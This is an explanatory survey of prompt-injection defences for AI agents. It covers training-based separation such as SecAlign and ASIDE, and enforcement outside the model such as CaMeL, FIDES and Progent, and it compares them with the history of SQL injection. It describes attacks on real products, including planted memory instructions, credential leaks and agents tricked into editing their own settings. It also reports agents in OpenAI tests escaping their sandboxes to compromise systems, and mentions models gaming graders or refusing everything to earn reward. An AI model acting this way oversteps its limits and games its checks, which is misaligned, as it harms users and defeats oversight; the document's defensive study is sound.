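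The team trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers. The tasks were easy, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying only in valid JSON, so that a failure would usually mean the model had obeyed the wrong source. A short program graded each answer, because models can learn to exploit a grader that is a language model. An attacker model wrote each conflicting message, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it based on the result, so the attacks became harder as the model improved. The team also added harmless requests that looked forbidden, to stop the model from earning rewards by refusing everything. When the team left these requests out, the model's helpfulness score fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

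Training raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's own static set of attacks against agents, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. Results on science and mathematics questions did not fall, though in ordinary chat the model's win rate against the older o1 fell from 71% to 66%. Training also made some shallower defences redundant. Repeating the trusted instruction after the untrusted text helped the original model, but most such additions gave the trained model little extra robustness for a larger loss of capability, and some made it less robust.

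A model that respects ranks depends on software that assigns them correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that once text has a privileged label, the model's training gives that text more influence. If a developer mistakenly passes a tool result to the model as a user message, any attacker's instructions in that result gain the user's authority.

### Fine-tuning on a separate channel for data

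*StruQ* (2024) uses ordinary software to put the trusted prompt and the untrusted data into separate fields. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples in this format so that it learns to follow instructions only in the prompt field.

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separate fields and also trains the model on answers to avoid. Each example contains a request, some data, and an instruction from another example inserted into the data. The user might want a recipe for the dish named in the data, which contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The good answer gives the recipe and the bad one discusses yoga. Training then minimises this quantity for each example:

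loss = −log σ( β log[p(good)/p₀(good)] − β log[p(bad)/p₀(bad)] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives to an answer, p₀ is the original model's probability, σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the original. The loss falls as the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. This method is called direct preference optimisation.

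Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, found that applying SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B cut its task success on AgentDojo from 59.8% to 6.2%. In training, SecAlign had always put the inserted instruction at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In an agent's context, the last instruction could be the user's own request, and the model then returned an empty reply.

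Chen and colleagues moved about half of the inserted instructions to the start of the data. They replaced the training answers, written by an old OpenAI model, with answers from the original Llama model so that training would not also change the model's style. The table compares the results with those of two commercial models. WASP is a benchmark of tasks on websites.

| | Llama-3.3-70B, no defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
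|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo task success | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| AgentDojo attack success | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| WASP task success | 62.2% | 45.9% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| WASP attack success | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0% | 0% | 1.2% |
| SEP attack success | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |

The jump to 84.5% on AgentDojo is specific to this Llama model. Without the training, it often failed to produce a usable tool call or repeated calls in a loop. On three other models, AgentDojo task success fell by 1.0 to 2.1 points, while attack success fell to between 0.7% and 2.2%.

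The training examples were general requests and included no agent tasks, so the resistance carried over to a new setting. The model also became better at treating commands as text. When asked to rewrite imperative sentences without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model. It should therefore have less trouble with meeting notes full of commands.

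The commercial models resisted almost all of the attacks on agents but often obeyed the instructions inserted into SEP's data, even though Chen and colleagues delivered that data as a tool result. These figures are attack success rates under several attack techniques, so they are not comparable with the scores that Zverev and colleagues reported. One possible reason for the difference between the agent attacks and SEP is that the companies train mainly against harmful requests, while SEP's are harmless. If so, the models have partly learned to recognise attacks, which is closer to what a detector does than to separating instructions from data in general.

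### Tagging each token

With markers or message roles alone, the word "send" enters the network as the same vector whoever wrote it, and the model has to infer its role from the surrounding text. *Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds a second vector to each token's embedding that indicates which of four ranks the text belongs to. The model learns these vectors during fine-tuning.

*ASIDE* rotates the embedding of each data token, and the rotation is not learned. It takes the embedding's numbers two at a time and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The rotation preserves the distances between data tokens, and the model can reuse what it learned in its original training. A developer then fine-tunes the model on ordinary instructions.

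In tests on six models with between 7 and 13 billion parameters, the rotation raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 points over models that had only markers and a prompt, usually with little change in utility. Segment embeddings brought no consistent gain. Both designs let a simple classifier identify every token's role at the embedding layer, but with segment embeddings the distinction weakened in later layers. To check that the rotation itself was responsible, the researchers gave the injected text unrotated embeddings, and the model followed it almost twice as often.

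These tests covered single exchanges, whereas an agent works over many rounds. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines StruQ's delimiters, SecAlign's preference training and segment embeddings to teach a hierarchy with more levels than earlier work used.

### Like a parameterised query, but without the guarantee

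In a parameterised query, the developer fixes the structure of a database command before supplying any values. StruQ and ASIDE closely resemble this in form. Software assigns a role to each piece of text and, if well written, can ensure that an email never ends up in the field for the user's request. That is enough for a database, which never interprets a value as part of the command, but a language model receives the role only as one more signal that it has learned to use.

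With the *ASIDE* rotation, Llama 3.1 8B often obeyed instructions in the data even though its embeddings marked each token's role. A classifier could read those roles from the embeddings with 100% accuracy, but attacks in one set of indirect injections still succeeded 41.3% of the time, compared with 43.3% without the rotation.

Hines and colleagues compare spotlighting to old telephone networks, which sent control tones along the same line as voices but at different frequencies. The separate frequencies prevented accidental interference, but people learned to imitate the tones and make free calls. Telephone companies solved this by moving the control signals to a separate network. Hines and colleagues see no straightforward way to do the same in current language models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* goes further and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past separation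 inside the model. It bases this on the record of broken defences and offers no proof.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop the changed address in Bob's case. In a related objection, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* that Spotlighting, StruQ, the instruction hierarchy and SecAlign all protect the current prompt, but none gives the model a lasting description of what the agent is for.

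### Cost and room for improvement

Supporters of training can reply that a learned boundary has few drawbacks and keeps getting better. Zverev and colleagues also tried preference optimisation, which raised the average separation of seven open models to 95.5% but cut their utility from 67.8% to 50.0%. They concluded that the problem probably needed a new approach, such as a change of architecture. Chen and colleagues later used the same kind of optimisation with better training data, and Llama-3.3-70B lost at most 2.7 points on any of eight benchmarks. The two teams measured usefulness differently, but the collapse and recovery on AgentDojo show how much the results depended on details of the training data. The trained model also needs no extra computation when it runs, unlike an agent with a separate detector.

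This training could still be stronger. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their models remain vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks, and Guo and colleagues propose training the attacker and the defender at the same time so that each improves against the other.

More training does not settle which instructions in untrusted text a model should follow. Meta-SecAlign trains a model to ignore all of them, and Chen and colleagues say it offers no protection when the agent has to decide which parts of its input to follow. OpenAI's 2026 rule lets a tool result add instructions that are compatible with the user's. But taken literally, it would also let the model follow a sentence in the meeting notes asking for a second email to a stranger, since sending that email is compatible with sending Bob the document. A developer who wanted to prevent this would have to write a higher-ranking instruction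 that forbids such additions, or rely on the model to infer that the user would not want the email sent.

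## The case for enforcing separation outside the model

Supporters of enforcement outside the model assume that an attacker may already control the model. They have ordinary software check every action against a policy, rather than relying on the model to infer whether the user wanted that second email.

### An untrusted model inside a trusted system

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model the way an operating system treats a program. An operating system cannot determine whether a program is trustworthy, so it checks each request to open a file or use the network. The paper draws the same kind of boundary around an agent's file access, commands, network traffic and anything the agent saves for later. The components that enforce the policy at this boundary form the trusted computing base, which has to work correctly for the system to be secure. It includes the host operating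 system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor. It excludes the model, most tools and everything those tools return.

The reference monitor comes from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that it must be impossible to bypass or alter, and small enough for people to verify.

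A language model makes a poor monitor by this standard. Its decisions can change from one run to the next or with small changes in the input, and nobody can specify precisely what it will permit. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode checks actions at the right boundary, but it is still a model, so an attacker might mislead it. A developer can read the rules of a fixed policy and analyse them with software. Removing a permission from the policy never makes a previously forbidden action possible, whereas retraining a model to resist one attack may weaken it against another.

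### Eleven attacks on real products

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports its position with eleven attacks on real agents and AI tools. It classifies them by five security principles:

- Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions that its task requires.
- Complete mediation means checking every request, with no way around the monitor.
- Tamper resistance means that untrusted components cannot alter the trusted computing base.
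- Secure information flow means keeping sensitive data from reaching places that the policy rules out.
- The "human weak link" principle means designing for people who approve the wrong request or misconfigure a policy.

The paper finds a violation of secure information flow in all eleven cases. The table lists the other principles that each attack violated.

| Target | What the attack did | Other principles violated |
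|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Hid private data in a link for the user to click | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin (exposed ports) | Put the agent's file system on the public internet | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT memory | Planted lasting instructions that sent later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Made the agent edit its own settings and run arbitrary commands | Tamper resistance |
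| DeepSeek | Ran a script in the user's browser and took over the account | Complete mediation |
| Command-line tools | Made the model output control codes that the terminal obeyed | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copied personal details from a logged-in site to the attacker's page | Human weak link |
| Devin (secrets) | Sent stored secrets to the attacker's server | Least privilege |
| Cursor | Leaked credentials after the agent read a malicious ticket | Least privilege |
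| Claude Code | Leaked secrets through a network command that needed no approval | Least privilege |
| Computer-use agents | Led the agent to paste and run a command from a web page | Least privilege, human weak link |

All eleven attacks violated the information flow principle, but this is weak evidence. The paper also counts accepting instructions of unknown origin as a violation, and every successful prompt injection involves that. Its classifications are also inconsistent, since the written accounts of the ChatGPT memory and Cursor attacks list more violations than the summary table. Ten of the eleven attacks come from one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, so they may not be typical.

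Amp's developers could have stopped the attack on their agent by preventing it from changing its settings file, regardless of the injected text. Copilot is harder to fix. The paper suggests filtering Copilot's links and requiring approval for access to sensitive data, but describes these measures as incomplete protection, partly because nobody can list every safe web address.

The paper also answers the objection that a capable agent will escape any enclosure. During internal tests at OpenAI with some safeguards disabled, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate with each other and reach the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI. No outside attacker directed them, so this was not prompt injection, but it tested the same kind of boundary. The paper attributes the escape to the implementation, because the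 package service could make outside requests on the agents' behalf, which gave them a way around the network restrictions. That is a fair defence of the principle, but developers must still find every such gap before an agent or attacker does.

### The planner and the quarantined model

Bob's case exposes a flaw in the two-model design that Willison (2023) set out in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. In this design, the planner model has the tools and the quarantined model reads the untrusted text. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes values between them.

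When the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested, the planner receives only that request. It has the controller open the meeting notes and store them under a name such as $VAR1. It then has the quarantined model find Bob's address in $VAR1, and the controller stores the answer as $VAR2. The document's name becomes $VAR3 in the same way. The planner then has the controller fetch the document named in $VAR3 and email it to the address in $VAR2. The controller fills in the real values, and the planner receives only the variable names.

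An instruction in the notes to send a second email can now reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send email. Willison lets the planner see that model's output only when the model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them before passing it on. The controller must never show the planner free text, which could carry another injection.

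*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses this design formally. If the plan is fixed, an injection cannot add a tool call. It can only make one of the quarantined model's answers wrong, which the plan then uses. In Bob's case, the wrong answer is the attacker's address. In another example, the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply that the plan was always going to send.

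Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that exposes the planner to untrusted text would undo the protection. An attacker could also use the displayed text to persuade the user to copy private data into a website.

### CaMeL's program and provenance labels

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system that is the source of the meeting-notes example, keeps the two models and also tracks where each value came from. In Willison's account, the planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter then runs the program and records which values each new value depends on.

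In Bob's case, the program reads the notes, and the interpreter labels them with their source and with who may read them. The program then queries the quarantined model for an email address. The answer depends on the notes, so it inherits their label, even if it looks like an ordinary address. Before the program sends the email, the interpreter checks the recipient and its label against the policy. The software can also ask the user about an unknown address.

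The design may also help with privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own computer could do it. The company that runs the planner would then never see the notes.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, tested how much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks by running it with two models on *AgentDojo*'s banking tasks. Five of 622 completed attack runs succeeded with the checks off, compared with none of 588 with the checks on. However, CaMeL also completed far fewer legitimate tasks with the checks on.

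Isolating the planner therefore stopped most of these attacks without any policy. Garby and colleagues explain this by dividing the 144 combinations of user task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needed an action that a plan for the user's task would not normally contain, such as a payment when the user had asked only for a summary of transactions. In the other 47, a plan made only for the user's task could also serve the attacker, as in Bob's case.

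Even in the first group, a badly chosen plan could let an attack through. One user task was to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a program that read the file and chose from the available tools based on its contents. The attacker's text could therefore determine the agent's actions even though the planner never saw it. With the policy checks off, this caused two of the five successful attacks.

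### Biba's integrity rule and FIDES

CaMeL's check on the recipient follows a rule from Kenneth Biba's 1977 model, which gives every component and every piece of data a level of integrity. A component that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and it may not change anything above its level. Narisetty and colleagues apply this rule to agents, so a component that has read untrusted data may not authorise a trusted action.

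Applying this strictly to an ordinary agent would stop it from sending any email after it opened the notes, even one the user had fully specified. Pairing a planner with a quarantined model avoids this restriction. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes the pair as a way to keep untrusted data out of the planner's context, so that the planner keeps its authority to act.

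*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a planner developed at Microsoft that gives each value an integrity label and a secrecy label. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the secrecy label can list the people who may read the value. When the software combines two values, the result is untrusted if either one was, and only people who could read both may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

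FIDES can then enforce two policies before a tool call:

- **Integrity:** a consequential action may run only if both the decision to call the tool and its arguments are trusted.
- **Secrecy:** a value may go to a set of recipients R only if R ⊆ S, where S is the set of people allowed to read it.

Developers can adjust the integrity policy for each tool. For a message, they can require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body, since otherwise the agent could never send anyone a summary of a web page. Under this policy, FIDES would block the agent from sending Bob's document if the address came from the editable notes, but would allow it if the address came from a company directory that outsiders cannot change.

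The secrecy policy is a second defence, because the attacker is not on the document's list of readers. It would also block the genuine request if Bob were not on that list. Costa and colleagues point out that this policy alone does not prevent injection, because an attacker can still change what the agent does as long as the data goes only to people allowed to see it.

FIDES also hides less from the planner than the original pair does. It puts a tool result into a variable only when showing the result would lower the planner's integrity or restrict where its output may go. If the planner needs information about a hidden value, it can query the quarantined model, which answers in a restricted format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among n options at most log₂ n bits. A developer can decide that this is too little for an attacker to exploit and let the answer affect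 an action. But even a one-bit answer can do harm if it determines whether an invoice is paid.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped all the attacks in *AgentDojo* except two, which its developers excluded as outside the policies' scope, according to Garby and colleagues. Without the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so hiding untrusted text from the planner was not enough on its own.

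### Progent's rules on tool calls

To use CaMeL or FIDES, a developer has to build the agent around a new planner. Progent is easier to add because it checks tool calls between an existing agent and its tools. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes rules that allow or forbid a tool call depending on its arguments. For example, a rule might let the agent send Slack messages only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent then receives an explanation and can try another way to complete the user's task.

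Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so Progent uses a language model to write them. The first policy depends only on the user's request and the list of available tools, both of which Shi and colleagues assume are safe. But the agent may need more permissions during the task. Suppose a user asks it to do everything on a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the policy only allows the agent to search for that email. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent emails on Slack, so the agent needs permission to read other emails and post a message. If one of those emails contains an injection, it may cause the model that updates the policy to let the agent forward the whole inbox.

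Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one, using a solver that can determine whether one set of logical conditions implies another. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An update can remove permissions without approval, but adding any requires it. A developer can configure Progent to refuse all additions, ask a person, or approve some or all of them automatically. If the injection causes the model to propose an update that allows forwarding the inbox, the solver will still detect that the update adds a permission.

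Progent cut attack success on *AgentDojo* from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on ASB, another benchmark for agents, from 70.3% to 3.9%. The initial policy alone brought the *AgentDojo* rate down to 2.5%. Shi and colleagues approved every request for more permissions in these tests, to simulate a careless user, so the results reflect how well the model wrote policies and don't show what the approval step adds. That step need not be intrusive, since only 6% of updates on *AgentDojo* required approval. Narisetty and colleagues found that one hand-written adaptive attack did not raise the average success rate against Progent.

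*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which appeared before Progent's latest revision, objects that people make mistakes when they write policies and that automatic updates depend on a model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver partly addresses the second objection by catching new permissions, but it cannot detect existing permissions that are too broad.

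In Bob's case, the user has not given his address, so the first policy might allow email to anyone. After the agent reads the notes, the model that updates the policy could restrict it to the address in them. If that address belongs to the attacker, the update takes effect without approval because it only removes permissions. Progent has no provenance labels that could reveal the problem. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks on the text an agent writes and attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one product.

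### What a proof can guarantee

The strongest formal guarantee for such systems is a form of noninterference, which here means that changing the untrusted input cannot change any output the system labels as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved a version of this for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, as does the conversation with the model. They checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, and wrote the LLMbda interpreter in Lean too, so the theorem applies to the software that calls the model.

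Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the theorem compares probabilities. Take two runs that differ only in untrusted text, and let μ and ν be the probabilities of their possible trusted outputs. The theorem allows these to differ only because some runs do not finish, for example when a policy check stops them:

Δ(μ, ν) ≤ ½ [div(μ) + div(ν)]

Δ is the statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities, and div is the probability that a run does not finish. If the runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, the distance is at most 3%. If they always finish, the attacker's text has no effect on the trusted output.

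The proof covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run, and does not assume the model behaves well. Garby and colleagues argue that such proofs are needed because label tracking is easy to get wrong. CaMeL, for example, can miss a leak when a program changes a variable only if a secret condition holds. If the program skips the change, CaMeL does not label the variable as secret, although its unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. FIDES deliberately does not track this kind of leak, because blocking it would rule out too many useful tasks.

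The guarantee still depends on developers labeling each data source correctly and putting checks in front of the sensitive tools. The program can also contain an endorsement, an explicit command to treat an untrusted value as trusted. Some tasks are impossible without one, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file. A second theorem shows that endorsing a value cannot weaken the protection of secrets, but an attacker may still benefit if the trust is misplaced.

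Garby and colleagues built an agent in LLMbda and tested it with three models on *AgentDojo*'s banking tasks. Two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever bill a file contained, the attacker had replaced the file's contents, and the planner had endorsed them. The software worked as designed, but no label could show that the bill was false, because the user had asked the agent to trust the file.

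All of these designs also need a correct policy, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that nobody has a reliable way to translate ordinary language into a formal one. Narisetty and colleagues add that the labels must be correct from the start. Most systems trust whatever the user types, so they would also trust an attacker's text that the user had pasted in. In the deployed version of FIDES, data that someone forgot to label counts as trusted.

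### A test of isolation on 649 attacks

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, measured how much isolation helps without provenance labels or a formal policy. They used attacks from a public challenge to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. They ran 22,899 of these attacks against a single gpt-5-mini agent on the open-source platform OpenClaw and kept the 649 that succeeded.

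They then divided the work between a reader agent, which could open emails and save a summary but not send anything, and an actor agent, which could send email but saw only the summary. They also tested structured messages, which put the summary into fixed fields such as sender, subject and action items.

| Design | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
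| Single agent with structured messages | 92 | 14.18% |
| Two agents without structured messages | 2 | 0.31% |
| Two agents with structured messages | 0 | 0% |

The baseline is 100% because Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had succeeded against the single agent, which had resisted more than 97% of the original set. Some of the 649 might have failed on a second attempt even with no defence. The test also leaves out attacks that failed against the single agent but might have worked against the pair.

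Isolation clearly prevented many more attacks than structured messages did. It is less clear that adding structured messages to isolation helped, because the difference was only two attacks. Even with no successes in 649 attempts, the true success rate for similar attacks could plausibly be as high as about 0.5%.

The isolation was also weaker than in the planner and quarantined pair, because the actor read text that the reader had written after seeing the attack. Willison's design forbids this. In the full system, injected content got into 63.7% of the summaries. The reader could not send an email because it had no tool for doing so, but nothing guaranteed that the actor would ignore an instruction in a summary. Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive the summary and influence the actor.

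### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

Developers can also restrict an agent without tracking every value. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six ways to limit the influence of untrusted data on an agent's actions. Two of them are the planner and quarantined pair and a program written in advance, as in CaMeL. The other four are simpler:

- **Action selector:** the model chooses from a list of preset actions and does not read their results.
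- **Plan then execute:** the agent fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as whether the file contains an invoice. An injection in one file can then corrupt only the answer for that file.
- **Context minimisation:** the software removes text that the model no longer needs, such as the user's original prompt, before the model writes its reply.

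*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends planning before execution partly because software can check the whole plan against a policy before anything runs. In Bob's case, this would stop the second email but not the changed address.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a test developers can apply before choosing any of these designs. It lists three properties: processing untrusted inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these in one session. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

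The agent that sends Bob his document has all three properties, because it reads editable notes, opens private files and sends email. Under Meta's rule, it should not do all three unsupervised. The rule is easy to apply but much coarser than FIDES, which could let the same agent send the document to an address from a trusted directory without human approval. Meta's rule is also meant to prevent only the most serious harm.

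### Controls in products by late 2026

The large AI companies already enforce some limits outside their models, including Claude Code's permission rules, Google's limits on tool sequences and OpenAI's sandboxes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* advised companies not to treat a valid login as permission for everything an agent might do with it. It also advised security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for and keep its tasks within set limits.

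These controls restrict what an agent can reach or do, but most do not track where a value came from. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that developers could add FIDES, which does track this, to agents built with its Agent Framework. FIDES labels content for integrity and secrecy and automatically carries the labels through tool calls. According to Microsoft, most agents in use at the time relied on a defensive system prompt or a hand-written list of permitted actions. The release makes provenance labels available to ordinary developers, but it does not show how many have adopted them.

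Microsoft has also built prototypes for coding agents. Its *Information-flow control* discusses an attack in which a stranger posts an issue in a public code repository, asking the agent to comment with information from a private one. One policy prevents untrusted data from influencing consequential actions, so the stranger's request could not make the agent post the comment. Another lets data go only to destinations that match its secrecy label, so private code could not appear in a public comment. Microsoft would ask the user to confirm only actions that matter, such as those that might reveal information to someone who didn't already have access to it. The confirmation could show where the untrusted data came from and who would receive the private information.

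## What SQL and shell injection showed about filters and separation

Database programmers faced the same choice between recognising hostile input and preventing any input from acting as a command for more than twenty years before anyone reported prompt injection.

### How a value can change a query

SQL is the language that programs use to send commands to databases. Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, use the example of an online shop that lets customers look up their saved credit cards. The page takes a customer's name and a number for the type of card, joins them to some fixed text, and sends the result to the database. For John and card type 2, it sends this:

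`SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2`

The database parses this text into a tree. The condition after WHERE has AND at the top and a comparison on each side. John's name and the number 2 each fill one place in the tree, as a value to compare with a column.

Suppose an attacker sends a card type that consists of the number 2, the word OR and a comparison that is always true. The page joins the strings as before. SQL groups AND before OR, so the database now builds a different tree:

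| Card type received | How the database groups the condition |
|---|---|
| The number 2 | (name is John) AND (card type is 2) |
| The number 2, then OR and a true comparison | ((name is John) AND (card type is 2)) OR (always true) |

The second condition holds for every row in the table, so the page displays every customer's card numbers.

A parameterised query prevents this by fixing the tree first. The program sends the database a query with placeholders:

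`SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname=? AND cardtype=?`

The database parses the query while the places for the two values are still empty. The program then supplies the values, and the database puts each one in its place without parsing it as SQL. If the card type contains the word OR, the database may reject the value because it isn't a number, or may find no matching card, but the query's condition still has one AND and two comparisons.

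### Defining injection by the parse tree

Su and Wassermann used this difference to write what they describe as the first formal definition of command injection in web applications. They treat an application as a function P that takes inputs i₁, …, iₙ and returns a query q. P builds q by joining constant strings to filtered inputs f(i), where f is whatever cleaning the program does. The developer chooses a set U of grammatical units that users may supply, such as numbers, names or whole conditions.

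A filtered input is a "valid syntactic form" if the parse tree has a node of a type in U that covers exactly that input and nothing else. The query q is an injection attack if:

1. q has a valid parse tree, and
2. at least one filtered input fₖ(iₖ) in q is not a valid syntactic form in that tree.

The first condition excludes garbled queries that the database would refuse to run. The second distinguishes John's query from the attack. In John's query, one node covers exactly the number 2. In the attack, the input includes half of one comparison, the OR and all of another, so no single node covers exactly that input.

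Under this definition, whether input counts as an injection depends on its position in the parse tree, not on what the attacker wanted or how suspicious the input looks. The words of a command to delete a table are dangerous in one position and harmless in another, such as the title of a question on a programming forum, so nobody can tell from the words alone whether they are dangerous.

Su and Wassermann acknowledge some limits. They assume that the constant strings express what the programmer meant, so a query the programmer wrote wrongly doesn't count as an attack. The right choice of U also depends on the application. For example, Bugzilla, a bug-tracking system, lets users store search conditions. An always-true condition there is only a very broad search, and allowing only single values would break the feature.

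### Escaping, blocklists and magic quotes

rain.forest.puppy (1998) gave an early public description of SQL injection in *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, published in the hacker magazine Phrack on Christmas Day that year. Microsoft's SQL Server 6.5 accepted several commands in one message, so a visitor to a website could "piggyback" a command on the one the page was meant to send. A colleague reported this to Microsoft, which, according to the article, replied that it was not a problem.

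One of the two Microsoft web technologies in the article already defended against injection by doubling single quotes, so that the database treats a quote as part of the text rather than the end of it. This protected text fields but not numeric ones, because SQL puts no quotes around numbers and an attacker had no quote to get past. The shop in Su and Wassermann's paper has the same gap eight years later. Its page doubles the quotes in both values, but the attack works through the card type because that column is numeric.

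rain.forest.puppy recommended escaping quotes and checking that numbers contained only digits. But the article's preferred remedy was to stop putting raw SQL in web pages, and instead to call procedures stored on the database server and pass the visitor's values as parameters. Readers thus had advice on both filtering and separation from the start.

Many developers relied on filtering. Some used a blocklist, which rejects input containing particular characters or phrases. Su and Wassermann note that a blocklist that forbids the single quote may turn away a customer called O'Brian and still leave numeric fields open. Escaping avoids the first problem but can fail when text is used more than once. Suppose a site escapes a new user's name correctly and stores it. The stored name contains an ordinary quote again, because the database removed the escaping when it read the command. If another page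 later puts the name into a new query without escaping it, because the developer trusted data from the site's own database, the attack works there. Security researchers call this a second-order attack.

The web language PHP automated escaping with a setting called magic quotes, which put a backslash before every quote in the data that arrived with a web request. This gave some protection even to developers who had never heard of SQL injection. But PHP added the backslashes before the program had decided what to do with the data. They didn't protect numeric fields, and they were wrong for values that went into a web page or an email, where O'Brian could appear as O\'Brian. Databases also differ in how they escape quotes. PHP's developers deprecated the feature in 2009 and removed it in version 5.4 in 2012.

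### Signature filters and web application firewalls

Companies also sold filters, which became known as web application firewalls, that sat in front of a website and needed no changes to its code. They compare each request with signatures, patterns typical of known attacks, and block any request that matches one. Su and Wassermann mention two early products, AppShield and InterDo, alongside hand-written pattern filters. They considered all of them better than no protection, but pointed out that none could guarantee anything about the structure of the query that reached the database.

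The author of a filter has to predict how another program will parse the text. Text that passes through a web application firewall usually goes on to several programs. The web server decodes the request, the application may trim or combine the values, and the database parses the result by the rules of its own SQL dialect. If the firewall interprets the text differently from any of them, it can let an attack through. SQL also offers many ways to write the same command, and database makers keep adding more.

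Researchers at the security company Claroty demonstrated this in December 2022. For years, most large databases had accepted SQL that handles JSON, a common data format. Firewalls from five major vendors, including Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare, did not recognise that syntax, so a SQL injection containing it could pass through them and still run on the database. All five vendors updated their products after Claroty told them. The updates closed that gap, but could not cover undiscovered differences between how the firewalls and databases read SQL.

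Attackers can also evade firewalls that use machine learning instead of signatures. In 2020, Luca Demetrio and colleagues published WAF-A-MoLE, a tool that repeatedly rewrites a SQL injection without changing its effect, using the firewall's score to choose which version to rewrite next. It got past every machine-learning firewall they tested.

A check on the finished query, such as Su and Wassermann's SQLCHECK, can do much better. SQLCHECK puts a random code before and after each user input, and the codes stay attached as the program assembles the query. It then parses the query with a modified SQL grammar in which a pair of codes may surround only a permitted grammatical unit. If the query doesn't parse, SQLCHECK blocks it. Otherwise it removes the codes and sends the query to the database.

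Su and Wassermann tested SQLCHECK on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. It blocked all 36,848 attacks and allowed all 7,648 legitimate requests, adding about three milliseconds per query. The attacks came from a list that another research group had compiled from real exploits, so nobody had designed them to defeat SQLCHECK. Su and Wassermann noted that an attacker could defeat it by trying enough combinations to find the right codes, which had only four letters. They proposed escaping any code that appeared in the input.

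SQLCHECK blocks attacks, as a firewall does, but it tracks which characters came from a user and parses the complete query with a grammar close to the database's own. A firewall in front of the website receives only the request. Narisetty and colleagues conclude that "detection lost and structure won", which is fair for filters that inspect input alone. But SQLCHECK is also a detector, and it worked because it enforced structure.

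Other researchers tried to make injected commands unintelligible. SQLrand, which Su and Wassermann describe, gives the application a randomised version of SQL's keywords. A proxy in front of the database translates them back, so an ordinary keyword typed by an attacker never reaches the database as a keyword. This requires a complicated setup and a key that has to stay secret. In *Spinner*, Wang, Jung and colleagues constantly randomise shell commands and XML as well as SQL, instead of detecting malicious input. They say that existing protections were still open to attacks on flaws in their design and implementation.

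### Parameterised queries and safer defaults

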